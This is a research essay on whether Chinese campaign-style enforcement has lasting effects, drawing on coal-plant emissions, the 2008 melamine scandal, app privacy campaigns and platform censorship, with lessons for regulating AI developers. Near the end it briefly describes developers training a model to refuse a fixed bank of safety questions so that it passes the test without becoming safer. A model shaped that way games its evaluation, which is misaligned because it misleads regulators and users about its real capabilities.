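In a separate analysis, Feng, Cheng and colleagues found lasting reductions mainly in sulfur dioxide and coarser particles (PM10). *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* reports that coarse particles, fine particles and carbon monoxide fell, while sulfur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and ozone did not fall significantly. Its proposed explanation is that the pollutants that fell matched the main ones on which the central government assesses local officials, and that those assessments may influence air quality more than the inspections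 do. Because the two studies disagree about sulfur dioxide, I would not put much weight on either list of pollutants. Both found that the gains were selective, which a general air quality index can hide.

Water pollution provides stronger evidence of a lasting effect. Pan and Hong (2022), in *Benefits and costs of campaign-style environmental implementation*, used annual data from 500 cities for 2009 to 2018 and found that the inspections reduced water pollution by an average of 20.7 percent. A change confined to the inspection month could hardly explain this drop, since a city that stopped polluting its water entirely for one month and then returned to normal would reduce its annual total by only about 8 percent. Either the improvement lasted after the inspectors left or something else reduced water pollution at the same time, which is possible in a period with many new environmental policies.

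### Whether repeating the inspections helps

Shen and colleagues provide the main evidence that regularized campaigns work between visits. Their data cover 16,870 firm-years from 2014 to 2018 in six heavily polluting industries, including paper, chemicals and power. They counted how often each firm's daily average emissions of dust, sulfur dioxide or nitrogen oxides exceeded the legal limit, and tested whether firms with a larger share of their city's industrial output broke the limits more often.

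Before the inspections, firms that accounted for more of their city's output had more violations. The working paper gives the effect as 0.07 percent more violations for each 1 percent increase in output, but its equation seems to imply a much larger effect, about 7 percent more violations for each additional percentage point of the city's output. The relationship was strongest in cities with a few dominant firms and during a party secretary's first two years in office. After the inspections, it was close to zero. It had weakened gradually since 2016 and was no longer statistically significant in 2018.

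This is good evidence that influential firms lost a privilege, though the gap could have closed without the air getting cleaner. Shen and colleagues compared firms only within the same province, to hold provincial policy constant. Inspectors visited whole provinces at a time, so the study has no uninspected group for comparison, and anything else that weakened powerful polluters after 2016 could have helped close the gap.

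The gap between inspection waves in the data is also short. The analysis treats 2018 as the year between two waves, and the result holds without 2016 and 2017, but inspectors returned for the look-back in 2018. The data for that year may therefore reflect the effect of frequent visits more than how firms behave when left alone.

Wu's thesis studies the look-back directly, and its results are less favorable to repeating inspections. Central scrutiny had a smaller effect the second time, which Wu attributes to plants having learned how serious the campaign was. But the effect may have lasted longer where inspectors paid direct attention to the plants that outranked their city governments. Inspections on a known schedule may therefore work only if companies that lapse between visits are penalized at the next one.

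The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Shen and colleagues compared firms under the same type of ownership, so their main results would not reveal whether centrally owned plants lapsed faster than locally owned ones. A chemical company that dominated its city's economy could have lost its protection in the same year that a centrally owned plant switched its scrubber off again.

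Beijing has also changed how it uses campaigns over a much longer period. In *Still Accurate to Call It “Campaign-Style”?*, Xu and Ma followed 25 years of efforts to clean up the Huai River and described two major revisions through which the central government standardized its campaigns there. It isn't clear that the campaigns succeeded, since the river needed them for 25 years, but industry in the area may also have changed over that time.

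The formal talks with local leaders that Dong and colleagues studied apply pressure with less effort than inspections, since they require no month-long visit. Their lasting effect is harder to establish because the leaders summoned came from places with serious pollution problems. Pollution that is unusually bad one year often improves somewhat the next, so a fair test must compare these places with equally polluted cities whose leaders were not summoned.

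### Investment, innovation and new local laws

Companies also spent more on pollution control after the inspections. Dong, Huang and Li's *Campaign-style enforcement and corporate environmental governance* (2025) uses annual reports from companies listed on China's stock exchanges for 2012 to 2019, covering 3,170 firm-years. It measures spending on projects such as wastewater treatment and sulfur removal as a share of each company's assets. After inspectors reached a province, its heavily polluting companies increased this spending relative to companies in cleaner industries. The increase was larger for small firms and in eastern China. Local governments brought about the increase mainly by punishing companies and seldom by subsidizing them, so the companies bore most of the cost.

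Close relations between business and government weakened the effect. Dong, Huang and Li treated closeness as a sign of collusion and measured it with a 2017 ranking of Chinese cities. Feng, Cheng and colleagues found that "close and clean" relations, meaning supportive but not corrupt, helped reduce air pollution. Both could be right, since access to a mayor can help a company get a permit for a new treatment plant or avoid building one.

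New equipment is a promising sign, but the spending figures cover projects under construction and do not show whether companies ran the equipment afterwards. The power plants in Karplus and Wu's study returned to their earlier pollution levels even though most had the means to clean up. Dong, Huang and Li excluded companies that reported no environmental investment in any of the eight years, so their result describes how much more the investing companies spent and provides little evidence about companies that never invested.

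There is some evidence that companies also changed how they produce things. Inderscience (2026), an academic publisher, summarizes a study by Gu and Liu that compared heavily polluting firms before and after inspection with firms that were not inspected. Green productivity, which is how much a firm produces from its inputs once pollution counts against it, rose significantly. The gains seemed to come more from cleaner technology and better processes than from temporary production cuts. Firms have a reason to keep using a more efficient furnace after inspectors leave because it saves fuel, while a scrubber only costs them money.

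Ding, Gao and colleagues found in *Governmental inspection and local legislation on environmental protection* that the inspections also led to more and better local environmental laws. *Tightening the grip*, an article on environmental governance under Xi Jinping, warns that ad hoc campaigns may undermine law-based enforcement in the long term. The two claims are compatible, because a province can pass a good law in response to an inspection and then wait for the next inspection before enforcing it.

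### Clean skies for summits and the cost of shutdowns

Some campaigns aim only for a temporary result. Dong, Huang and Li describe how, before a major event, the host city and its neighbors halt industrial production, suspend construction and restrict traffic so that visitors will see blue skies. The best-known example is the November 2014 summit of Asia-Pacific leaders (APEC) in Beijing, where the unusually clear skies became known as "APEC blue". Traffic, industrial production and air pollution then returned to normal.

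These shutdowns show how much pollution falls when a government stops economic activity for a week or two, but they reveal very little about compliance, because clean factories have to stop too. A rebound in pollution after a summit is therefore weaker evidence against campaigns than one after an inspection, which is meant to make firms follow the rules.

Shutdowns used as ordinary enforcement can be too expensive to sustain, as they were in Linyi in 2015. Shen and colleagues are otherwise fairly positive about the central inspections, but acknowledge that they substantially disrupted production and people's lives. Dong, Huang and Li cite earlier research that found damage to local growth, employment and citizens' political support.

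In *Denise van der Kamp on how China's environmental businesses are regulated*, an interview with Marquis, van der Kamp argued that the shutdowns do protect the environment, but much less efficiently than outside observers might assume. She doubts that the government will soon move away from blunt enforcement, and sees the same approach in Chinese food safety and in Europe's COVID lockdowns. The inefficiency matters for how long compliance lasts, since a city under economic strain has a strong reason to let its factories reopen and pollute as before.

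### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. A power plant can switch off its scrubber in an afternoon, but a treatment plant takes years to build and lasts even longer. Researchers who measured weekly sulfur dioxide were therefore bound to see a larger rebound than those who measured annual investment.

| Study | What it measured | After the inspectors left |
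|---|---|---|
| Karplus and Wu | Weekly sulfur dioxide near 973 coal power plants | Back to earlier levels in two to three months |
| *Could campaign-style enforcement improve environmental performance?* | Daily air pollution in cities | Improvement grew and persisted |
| Feng, Cheng and colleagues | Daily air quality in 285 cities | Overall index drifted back up; gains lasted mainly in two pollutants |
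| Pan and Hong | Annual water pollution in 500 cities | Average reduction of 20.7 percent, too large for a one-month effect |
| Shen and colleagues | Gap in violations between influential firms and others | Gap no longer significant by 2018 |
| Dong, Huang and Li | Listed companies' spending on pollution control | Higher spending by heavy polluters |

Differences in measurement can't explain all of the disagreement. Jia and Chen studied daily city air, as did Feng, Cheng and colleagues, but the two studies disagreed about how it changed over time. City air also contains emissions from thousands of sources, including cars and home stoves, so it is weaker evidence than plant-level data of whether a particular firm complied. The title of Li, Sun and Meng's (2026) study of these interventions, *Political gestures or tightening mandates?*, still fairly describes the debate.

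Whether compliance lasted probably depended a lot on the equipment a firm already owned. Coal plants could run their scrubbers for a month, but a factory without treatment equipment had to buy some, close or move, all of which are harder to undo. If this is right, a first campaign against a neglected problem should have a more lasting effect than later campaigns against firms that are already equipped. It would also help explain why the look-back achieved less.

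A campaign's effect can last longer if officials still face sanctions after it ends. A mayor whose career depends on fine-particle readings has a reason to care about them all year, which may be why pollutants included in the official assessments fell more than others in one of the studies. By contrast, the central plants, which a city's leaders could not easily discipline, were the first to lapse.

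Continuous monitoring alone did not make influential firms comply with emission limits. By 2018, China had monitors at nearly 30,000 of its most polluting plants, which Shen and colleagues say produced over 75 percent of industrial emissions. Outside contractors installed the monitors, cameras watched them around the clock, and provincial websites published the readings every hour. Influential firms still broke the limits more often than others before the inspections began, because local bureaus had discretion over what to do about a bad reading.

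Firms can also interfere with the readings. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compares readings from monitors at coal plants with satellite data after stricter limits took effect in July 2014. Sulfur dioxide concentrations fell by 13.9 percent according to the monitors, but on average by only about half as much in the satellite data. Satellites measure the air above a region and monitors measure the gas in a chimney, so the two need not match exactly. But they agreed less in areas where the limits had tightened most, which is where plants had the strongest reason to underreport, and instrument error alone would not easily explain that pattern.

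Shen and colleagues cite a comparison of monitor data with on-site tests. It found no significant manipulation, but it could not rule out plants turning monitors off when emissions rose. The researchers dropped the highest 1 percent of readings as probable errors. This is a sensible way to clean the data, but it may have removed real violations, possibly the worst ones.

### Hazards that nobody measures continuously

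We know about the rebound at power plants only because the monitors kept running after the inspectors left. An inspector who tested each plant on the first and last day of the visit would have recorded a success in nearly every city. In fields without continuous measurement, a campaign that failed in the same way would look successful, so published results from those fields probably overstate campaigns' effectiveness.

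The pollution studies apply best to AI duties that outsiders can check repeatedly, such as labeling AI-generated images. A researcher could test a chatbot every week to see whether compliance slipped two months after a campaign, much as Karplus and Wu did with sulfur dioxide.

The evidence is much less informative about work inside a developer, such as testing whether a new model can help with cyberattacks. A plant that turns off its scrubber emits more sulfur dioxide the same day, but the harm from neglecting safety tests may be rare, so a year without an incident would not show that the tests were still effective. Researchers could count safety staff or published test results, but these resemble the investment figures in the pollution studies, which show what a company has bought but not whether it uses it.

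The pollution evidence can't show whether unmeasured safety work would lapse faster than sulfur control did, because almost all of it concerns hazards that someone was already measuring. Firms might keep up the work longer where it is useful to them, as with the cleaner production methods in Gu and Liu's study. But they might also drop it sooner, since even a determined regulator couldn't see them stop.

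## Do campaigns remove the hazard or only what is tested? Evidence from food safety

Food regulators test samples, and laboratories detect only the substances they test for. Regulators have no equivalent of the hourly sulfur dioxide readings that revealed the rebound at Chinese power plants. In January 2008, Chinese officials declared a national food safety campaign a complete success. That September, melamine, an industrial chemical used to make plastics, turned up in Chinese infant formula.

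### The campaign of 2007

In August 2007 the Chinese government began a four-month campaign covering farm produce, food processing, restaurants, pork, medicine, exports and other areas. The campaign came after contaminated Chinese ingredients got into pet food in North America and companies recalled millions of Chinese-made toys, mainly because of lead paint. In *China stands for quality*, Wu (2007), the vice-premier in charge, promised both to solve the major problems and to set up supervision of the whole production process.

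Officials reported that inspectors had shut 192,400 unlicensed food producers, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *China Says Food Safety Push Hits Targets Early*. They also reported that all 98,000 food manufacturers in the official count had registered and that 120,000 small workshops had signed pledges to meet quality standards. On January 14, 2008, Pu Changcheng, deputy head of the national quality inspection agency, announced that the campaign had met all its objectives. He said the practice of making food with non-food materials had been "basically eliminated" (Blanchard, *China says product safety push a complete success*, Reuters).

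The US Embassy in Beijing was less sure. In a cable two weeks later, *Food Safety Campaign Won, but the Real Battle Is Just Beginning* (2008), it objected that nobody had earlier data to compare with these totals. A fall in the share of substandard goods would have been better evidence, but four months was too short to show one. The embassy also thought the campaign had mainly reached larger companies, although 79 percent of China's 448,000 food businesses had ten or fewer employees. Wu Yi admitted that many seasonal shops still had no certificate. China had issued rules for recalling unsafe food the previous August, but it had not decided which agency would be in charge of a recall.

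Senior officials also saw an industry that had been tidied up before they arrived. Teams of inspectors went ahead of Wu Yi when she toured 11 cities in Guangdong with 320 officials, according to another American cable, which Scoop published as *Vice Premier Wu Yi's Product Safety Parade Hits South China*.

### Melamine in infant formula

Sanlu, one of China's largest dairy companies, was receiving complaints about sick babies by December 2007, the campaign's last month. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009), a study by World Health Organization staff, reconstructs what followed. The first child died on May 1, 2008. Sanlu found melamine in its products in June but did not tell the local government until August, and the provincial government learned of it only on September 9. That day, a newspaper reported that 14 infants in Gansu province had kidney stones after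 drinking one brand of formula.

A week later the central government told the public that 22 companies had sold contaminated formula. By December 1, after screening 22.4 million people, the health authorities had recorded 294,000 cases among children. Hospitals had admitted 51,900 of these children, and six had died. Gossner and colleagues thought the true number of cases was probably higher, because many children with stones had no symptoms.

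The complaints in December suggest that contaminated formula was already on sale during the campaign, though nobody knows exactly when the contamination began, and some of it may have started after the inspectors had finished. Melamine was a known danger by then because it had poisoned pets in the United States in 2007. The campaign was partly a response to those poisonings, but it did not lead anyone to find melamine in milk.

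### Why the protein test missed it

Laboratories normally estimate the protein in food by measuring its nitrogen. Protein contains nitrogen and water does not, so watered-down milk gives a low reading. Melamine is cheap and rich in nitrogen, and the standard test cannot tell its nitrogen from protein's. People at milk-collecting stations watered the milk and then added melamine, which made the protein content look normal.

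The test measured nitrogen correctly. More inspectors or more samples would not have helped, because contaminated milk would have passed every time. Harsher penalties for a low reading might even have made things worse. They give a supplier a reason to stop watering the milk, but also a reason to hide the water, and hiding it was cheap. (There is no evidence that the 2007 campaign actually had this effect.)

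When the authorities tested for melamine itself in September, they identified the 22 companies within days. The technology was already available, as Sanlu had detected melamine three months earlier. But routine testing measured protein and did not cover melamine, and Sanlu kept quiet for weeks about what it had found.

A melamine test also detects only one adulterant. *Voltamperometric Discrimination of Urea and Melamine Adulterated Skimmed Milk Powder* names urea as another substance dishonest producers use to raise the nitrogen reading. Inspectors who add a new test after each scandal will therefore tend to miss the next adulterant, unless they also check where the milk comes from and who handles it.

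### New laws and a second round of licensing

China's first national Food Safety Law followed in 2009 and set stricter standards for production, testing and recalls. In early 2008, the embassy had reported with some surprise that the campaign contributed nothing to the draft law. The scandal probably did more to strengthen the law, but because a draft already existed, neither the campaign nor the scandal fully explains it.

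Enforcement remained weak after 2009. *Food fraud and the perceived integrity of European food imports into China* lists problems including the huge number of small suppliers, unclear responsibilities and penalties too low to deter fraud. Legislators revised the law in response, and the new version took effect in 2015.

Tons of melamine-contaminated dairy products that officials thought had been destroyed also resurfaced, and in February 2010 the government set up a food safety commission that included three vice-premiers. That October the commission began a nationwide inspection to find out whether the previous year's crackdown had been "effective", according to Food Safety News' *China Kicks Off Nationwide Food Safety Inspection* (2010).

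In November 2010 the quality inspection agency ordered every dairy company to apply for a new license. Applicants had to have equipment to test for additives (eFeedLink, 2011). Xinhua's *Nearly half of China's dairy firms fail to get new licenses* (2011) reported the results, which the agency published on April 2, 2011. Regulators reviewed infant formula makers again under stricter rules in 2013 and 2014, and Just Food reported the outcome.

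| Review | Companies reviewed | Companies licensed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dairy companies, 2011 | 1,176 | 643 | 55% |
| Infant formula makers only, 2011 | 145 | 114 | 79% |
| Infant formula makers, 2014 | 133 | 82 | 62% |

Of the 533 dairies without a new license in 2011, 426 failed outright and 107 had to suspend production and improve, according to TradeArabia's *China cracks down on dairy producers* (2011). The agency warned them not to resume production secretly. They could restart legally if they met the standard, according to FoodNavigator-Asia's *China orders closure of up to half its dairies after safety inspections* (2011). The number of licensed formula makers in China rose from 114 in 2011 to 133 in 2014, so some may have restarted, though new companies could also explain the increase.

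The relicensing looked a lot like a campaign, with a central order, a deadline and mass closures. But unlike the 2007 drive, which let workshops carry on exactly as before once they signed a pledge, it required dairies to own testing equipment to get a license. As with the scrubbers at power plants, owning the equipment doesn't prove that a company uses it, but it at least allows a dairy to check its suppliers' milk.

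Relicensing also made the industry more concentrated, which was one of its stated aims. China Daily (2011) quoted a prediction that Yili and Mengniu, the two biggest companies, would take over the 10 percent of the market held by small firms. Both had sold contaminated products in 2008, as had Sanlu, which was also very large. Size had not been enough to protect customers, even though a large company can afford better laboratories and has a valuable brand to lose, and regulators can watch a few hundred companies more easily than a thousand.

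### What later tests found

Melamine poisoning on the scale of 2008 has not recurred, but it is harder to say how much safer Chinese food has become overall. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Chinese Consumers' Trust in Food Safety Surveillance Sampling of Commonly Consumed Foods*, state that food became safer over the previous five years and partly credit official sampling. But they surveyed 4,408 consumers about trust and did not measure food safety.

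Li and Bo (2022) are more critical in *Quantitative Evaluation of Supervision Sampling Efficiency of Food Safety in China*. Regulators took 4.7 million samples in 2019, about 27 times as many as in 2015. Over the same years, a food safety index with a scale of 0 to 500 fell from 296 to 264. Li and Bo also examined 919,630 tests of processed food from 2017 to 2019. Since 2013, regulators have been supposed to concentrate on the types of food that failed most often the year before, so they should find more bad food than they would by choosing at random. Li and Bo divided the actual failure rate by the rate they would expect from random sampling. The provincial average was 0.81 in 2017 and 0.87 in 2019, so on average regulators found less bad food than random sampling would be expected to find.

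The ratio shows whether regulators picked the right types of food, but not whether they picked the right companies or tested for the right substances. This is because Li and Bo had no truly random sample, so they estimated one by reweighting the official tests according to how many companies made each type of food. In the same data, the failure rate of samples fell from about 2.5 percent to 1.8 percent. Food may have become safer, or inspectors may have been taking more samples from products they expected to pass.

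Results since then are mixed. *Analysis on Unqualified Results of Sampling Inspection of National Food Safety Supervision* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that failure rates rose in only three of 34 categories between 2020 and 2022. But two of those three, farm produce and restaurant food, made up more than half of all samples. The rate rose from 2.23 to 3.63 percent for farm produce and from 5.99 to about 8 percent for restaurant food.

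These figures would not reveal a new adulterant like melamine, because a failure rate counts only the substances that laboratories already test for. *Quality and Safety Risk Control in the Food Supply Chain* (March 2026) acknowledges that conditions have improved but describes recent scandals that came out through the media, including pickled cabbage made in earth pits and a rat's head in packaged duck necks.

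Chinese parents doubted the safety of domestic milk for years after the 2008 melamine scandal. Wang, Murphy and Zou (2026), in *Has China's dairy market recovered from the 2008 melamine scandal?*, found that domestic milk production grew by 2.31 million tonnes a year from 1995 to 2008, then hardly at all until 2019. People kept buying more dairy products, and imports filled the gap. The study compares growth before and after 2008 without accounting for most other influences on the industry, so it may overstate the scandal's effect. Distrust of domestic milk is also a poor measure of how dangerous it was. Still, the campaigns and new licenses evidently did little to persuade buyers in that period.

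### Too many producers to inspect

The political scientist Yasuda thinks China has struggled to regulate food mainly because its food system is so large. The country had more than 240 million farmers and a million food processors at the time of his research, according to the Paulson Institute's *How China Can Fix Its Food Safety System*. A family workshop may be unable to follow rules strict enough for an exporter, and the rules it can follow may be too weak for a factory supplying the whole country. *Why Food Safety Fails in China* (Yasuda, 2015) describes four failed attempts to deal with this: campaigns, coordinating bodies, model production zones, and separate rules for different kinds of producer. Campaigns are fairly cheap, but they can leave producers unsure what the rules will be afterwards.

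Yasuda's argument explains why the 2007 campaign collected pledges from small workshops, since inspectors could not have examined 120,000 of them properly in four months. The argument explains the melamine case less well. The chemical entered the milk at small collecting stations, but it reached babies through 22 manufacturers, and regulators could have tested the products of all 22 in a week.

Local offices also have to choose how to use limited staff. Lai and Lan (2024), in *复合选择性执行*, a case study of local food regulation, found that overloaded officials shift their effort from punishment to inspection, which takes less work. They inspect what seems most closely connected to safety, but whether they punish a violation depends largely on how hard their superiors press them. A campaign would then produce more punishments without necessarily revealing more violations, and when the pressure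 eased, local officials would go back to inspecting without punishing.

Pressure from above can have lasting effects on what officials display. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *The Chinese Communist Party and regulatory transparency in China's food industry*, scored the websites of local food regulators from 0 to 4, with one point each for naming violators, publishing test results, taking reports from the public and explaining food safety. After the party's discipline inspectors visited a province in 2013 or 2014, scores rose by about 1.7 points and stayed higher for four years. New provincial food safety commissions had no measurable effect. The 1.7-point estimate looks too large, because inspectors had visited every province by 2015 and the national average had risen by only about half a point since 2013. A regulator could also raise its score without making food safer.

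### What the campaigns contributed

The 2007 campaign probably removed some dangerous food from sale. It also gave regulators a better idea of how many small producers existed and made food safety a national political issue. But it did not change the protein test or give dairies a reason to report contamination, and these were the weaknesses that mattered most in 2008.

Direct testing for melamine probably did the most to reduce that hazard, because it removed the advantage of adding the chemical. The relicensing made the ability to test more common, and the new law gave regulators firmer grounds for punishing companies that didn't test. These effects are hard to separate because all three changes came within about three years. Tighter control by large buyers may have helped too. The China Daily report describes producers of milk powder and pasteurized milk that could already trace milk to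 a particular cow in 2011, which makes it much harder for a middleman to add anything unnoticed.

The campaigns' main contribution may have been speed. Without strong pressure from Beijing, the agency would have had trouble refusing licenses to nearly half of an industry in five months, especially where a dairy was an important local employer. If so, a campaign is useful for quickly introducing a better test or a stricter license, and the lasting improvement comes from the test or license. Regulators now seem to be combining campaigns with licensing. China Briefing's *China's New Infant Food Safety Campaign Signals a Shift Toward Continuous Compliance* describes a recent campaign on infant foods other than formula in which regulators inspect manufacturers' existing plants and can count repeated failures against them when they renew their licenses.

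### From dairies to AI developers

China has few frontier AI developers, so the CAC could examine all of them in the time food inspectors needed for a single city. The problem Yasuda describes arises downstream, among the many small companies that download open weights, modify them and build products with them. As with milk, a rule for the large producers would not control what other companies add or remove.

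A threat to close a leading AI company would also be less believable than a threat to close a village dairy. The 2011 relicensing affected small dairies most, and the two market leaders survived even though they had sold contaminated products.

A bigger difficulty is that tests for dangerous AI capabilities are still immature, whereas chemists could detect melamine reliably once somebody decided to look for it. A developer under pressure to pass a fixed bank of questions can train its model to refuse those questions and others like them. The people who added melamine knew they were cheating, but an engineer who corrects one failed answer after another may sincerely but mistakenly believe that the model is becoming safer.

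Sanlu also knew about the melamine well before any official did, and an AI developer would similarly learn of a hazard before regulators. The dairy rules addressed part of this problem by requiring companies to own testing equipment. A similar rule for AI could require developers to have staff and computing power for safety tests, but it would also need to set a deadline for reporting alarming results.

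## Do internet firms keep the compliance systems that campaigns make them build?

Internet companies are a closer comparison for AI developers than dairies or power plants. The CAC regulates both the internet and AI industries, and companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent belong to both. Over about a decade of campaigns, internet companies added privacy checks to app development, and the largest platforms hired thousands of people to review what users post. Most of this capacity seems to have survived from one campaign to the next. It is less clear how much the campaigns contributed to this, since the companies were also under steady pressure between them.

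### Privacy checks inside app companies

Jing and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers in the fall of 2023, four years into the ministry's app-privacy campaigns. The engineers described several things their employers now did routinely.

| Practice | Engineers who described it | Size of their companies |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy training | 7 | Five large (over 1,000 employees), two small |
| Privacy checks at several stages of development | 6 | Large and small |
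| Specialist check before submitting an app to the stores | At least 5 | Mostly large |
| Sharing solutions in online groups | 5 | All large |

Once the app is finished, the company sends it for the specialist check to its own security team or an outside testing firm, which monitors the app's access to sensitive data on the phone and tells the developers what to fix. One engineer said this was necessary even when lawyers had approved the design, because the code doesn't always match it. Other companies consider privacy earlier, when they design a feature. In training sessions, some companies go through past violations with new employees, and two engineers said their employers invited officials to explain the rules.

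The numbers in the table don't show how common these practices are. An engineer who never mentioned training may still have received it.

Companies have good reasons to keep such checks, since they lose revenue and customers when their apps are removed from the stores. Individual engineers are under pressure too, because companies cut their pay or bonuses if their code causes a violation. Engineers' attitudes may also have changed. Seven engineers said they were committed to collecting only the data that a feature needs. One recalled working, before the campaigns, on a flashlight app that accessed users' calendars and signed them up for unauthorized charges.

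The interviews can't show what companies would do if the campaigns stopped, because the latest campaign had begun only that February. App stores provide some later evidence. In December 2024, the phone maker vivo tested an academic publishing app for its store and flagged it for collecting too much personal data. Vivo's checklist was based partly on the ministry's notices of 2020 and 2023, so the store was still applying the 2020 notice more than four years after the ministry issued it.

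### Approval that expires

The standards were much less stable. Eight engineers told Jing and colleagues that different stores gave conflicting results for the same app. Each store writes its own test rules from the official notices and updates them at its own pace, and some stores outsource the work to several testing firms. Two engineers could not reproduce violations that appeared only on the phone models the stores had used. Another said that Bluetooth information did not count as personal data at first but did within a month. Companies therefore spend part of the five-day correction period working out whether a complaint is correct and whose code caused it.

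Even a careful review covers only the version the store tested. Many apps load new features after approval, and the stores have no practical way to review them all. An engineer on a security testing team said the team had too much to test to guarantee compliance after every change. Six engineers also worried that some apps evade the reviews altogether, and one of them thought this was common among large companies.

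The stores' tests also focus on data that software can easily detect. An app gets a phone's device identifiers through a fixed set of system functions, so a testing tool can monitor calls to those functions. Phone numbers and family details can appear anywhere in an app, and one engineer said the tools hardly covered them, although he considered them more sensitive. The protein test for milk had a more serious version of this problem.

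The study has limits beyond its small sample. Jing and colleagues recruited most of the engineers through WeChat groups for people who work on privacy compliance, so they probably missed engineers at companies that ignored the subject. None of the engineers criticized the central government directly, which the researchers thought might reflect self-censorship. Ant Group, which runs one of China's largest payment apps, helped fund the research.

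### What changed in the apps themselves

Measurements of the apps are less encouraging than the interviews. *Before and after China's new Data Laws* (Kollnig, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared versions of 634 Chinese iPhone apps from early 2020 and October 2021. The share that asked for some form of consent soon after the user first opened the app rose from 21.8 percent to about 45 percent. But in both years, 92 percent of the apps contained at least one tracking library, which is ready-made code that can send data about users to another company. The average number per app rose slightly, from 4.7 to 4.9.

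Apps contacted slightly fewer tracking addresses before the user had agreed to anything, an average of 3.4 when first opened, down from 3.7. They were also more likely to ask for consent, but 77 percent of those that asked offered only a yes or no, and these usually closed if the user refused.

This looks like visible compliance, in which companies meet the requirements that inspectors can easily check, whether or not the underlying hazard falls. But a tracking library is not illegal in itself, and an app with proper consent may be allowed to use one. The comparison also can't separate the effects of the campaigns from those of China's Personal Information Protection Law, adopted in August 2021, and Kollnig and colleagues made no claim about causes. Their sample left out apps that had disappeared from the store by 2021, which may have included some of the worst. It also began after the first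 campaign had officially ended, so the baseline would already include any early gains.

A 2022 report from Huawei on its own app store gives some idea of how often apps lapse after approval. Huawei carried out more than 300,000 retests that year and took action in over 80,000 cases where an app had complied when it was listed but later appeared to break the rules. Some 150,000 retests concerned privacy, and these led to more than 40,000 removals. Huawei presumably concentrated on apps it suspected, and it may have counted some apps more than once, so we can't conclude that a quarter of all apps lapse. But the figures suggest that the stores now do far more routine enforcement than the ministry's own total of about 3,000 removals would indicate. (Huawei organized its retests into more than 200 "special actions", so it seems to have adopted the campaign format too.)

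Most companies probably fix a problem once a regulator points it out. According to DataGuidance, regulators in Shanxi province checked 12,891 apps and issued 478 correction notices, but named and removed only 65 apps. But new violations keep appearing, including at large companies. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's first list of violating apps in 2022 was its 21st since 2019 and included a live-streaming platform from Xiaomi (*Beijing names another 107 apps for data violations*, South China Morning Post, 2022). In a draft of its 2023 notice, the ministry acknowledged that some companies still broke the rules from time to time.

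Some violations may be deliberate. Deep News' *Regulatory Crackdown on Misleading App Redirects and Pop-ups* describes a list of 31 apps and software kits, including Baidu's file-storage app, many of which forced or tricked users into opening other pages. The practice became more noticeable around a June shopping festival, when advertising is presumably worth more. A company might know the rule and still decide that a few weeks of extra income are worth the risk.

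### How platforms came to employ thousands of reviewers

The CAC has run Qinglang since 2016, according to the International Campaign for Tibet's *China launches three month crackdown on the internet* (2026). In a typical content campaign, officials announce the kinds of material they want removed, and platforms delete posts and close accounts. In late 2018, for example, after officials had warned Weibo and Tencent about self-publishing accounts, the CAC's Beijing branch reported closing 110,000 such accounts and deleting 496,000 of their articles, according to Sixth Tone.

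To keep up, a platform needs software that blocks suspicious posts or sets them aside, and people to judge the posts that the software can't. Weibo, the microblogging site, had about 150 reviewers at the time of the internal logs described in China Digital Times' *Documents Show How Weibo Filters Sensitive News*. Its review department was in Tianjin, where rent was low and there were plenty of graduates. Douban, Tencent and ByteDance later set up review operations there too, as China Books Review's *Censors Life* (2026) recounts.

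ByteDance is the best-documented case of a company promising more staff under pressure. Lai (2018) reported that after an earlier crackdown, ByteDance's news app, Toutiao, was planning by January 2018 to hire 2,000 reviewers, with priority for Communist Party members. But on April 9, app stores removed Toutiao and three other news apps on official orders, according to The China Project's *Bytedance*. Toutiao's suspension was to last three weeks, though existing users could keep using the app. The next day, the broadcasting regulator ordered ByteDance to permanently shut its joke-sharing app, Neihan Duanzi.

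ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologized on April 11. He admitted that the company had "lagged behind in building up a filtering system" while it expanded, according to Caixin Global's *Regulator Finds Nothing to Laugh About With Joke-Sharing App* (2018). He promised to increase the review staff from 6,000 to 10,000, blacklist banned users and develop better filtering technology, according to BloombergQuint's *China Freezes Out Tencent, Toutiao Apps as Crackdown Widens* (2018).

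It is uncertain whether ByteDance reached 10,000 reviewers, but it clearly kept a large operation. Batke and Edelson's *II. Service-Level Censorship* cites a 2019 Chinese news report that put the company's reviewers at more than 3,000 in one city. ByteDance also gave a subsidiary work that it had once outsourced to a staffing company, according to the Open Technology Fund's *A Silent, Silencing Industry* (2025). It would have had little reason to do that if it expected to need reviewers for only a few months.

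The same study counted more than 1.73 million job advertisements from 2015 to 2022 that listed reviewing content among the duties. In the early years this was usually a side task for an editor or website manager, but by 2018 most of the advertisements were for full-time review jobs. The count is only a rough measure of demand, because an automated classifier identified only about 560,000 of the advertisements with high confidence, and a company that keeps losing staff has to advertise again. Other platforms did build big teams. The video site Bilibili had 3,800 manual reviewers, according to company figures cited by Shang.

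The study found no clear evidence that companies hired more reviewers after the CAC punished them. Hiring seemed to follow the growth of the companies' own products, especially video and live streaming, which are hard to check automatically. Campaigns may still have had an effect, since a company may start hiring when it sees a rival punished, and comparing punished companies before and after their penalties would miss that. But a fast-growing platform needs more reviewers even without a campaign, and ByteDance was growing very fast in 2018.

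### Whether the filters relaxed afterwards

Ruan, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues (2020), in *The Intermingling of State and Private Companies*, directly measured how strictly the chat service WeChat censored messages around the Communist Party Congress of October 2017, which staff numbers don't measure. The Congress put platforms under short-term pressure similar to that of a Qinglang campaign. The researchers sent text from news articles between their own test accounts, noted which messages failed to arrive, and shortened those messages to find the words responsible. WeChat blocks a message if it contains every part of a banned combination, in any order.

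Researchers found 531 blocked combinations related to the Congress. New blocks surged in the days before it opened, and most of the combinations were still blocked a month after it closed. By September 2018, WeChat was still running the filter but had unblocked 402 of the combinations, or 75.7 percent.

Some of that relaxation was probably harmless from the government's point of view, since speculation about who will be promoted matters less once everybody knows. The test also covered only one platform and one unusually sensitive event. A similar test before, during and after an ordinary Qinglang campaign would be better evidence of whether platforms comply between campaigns.

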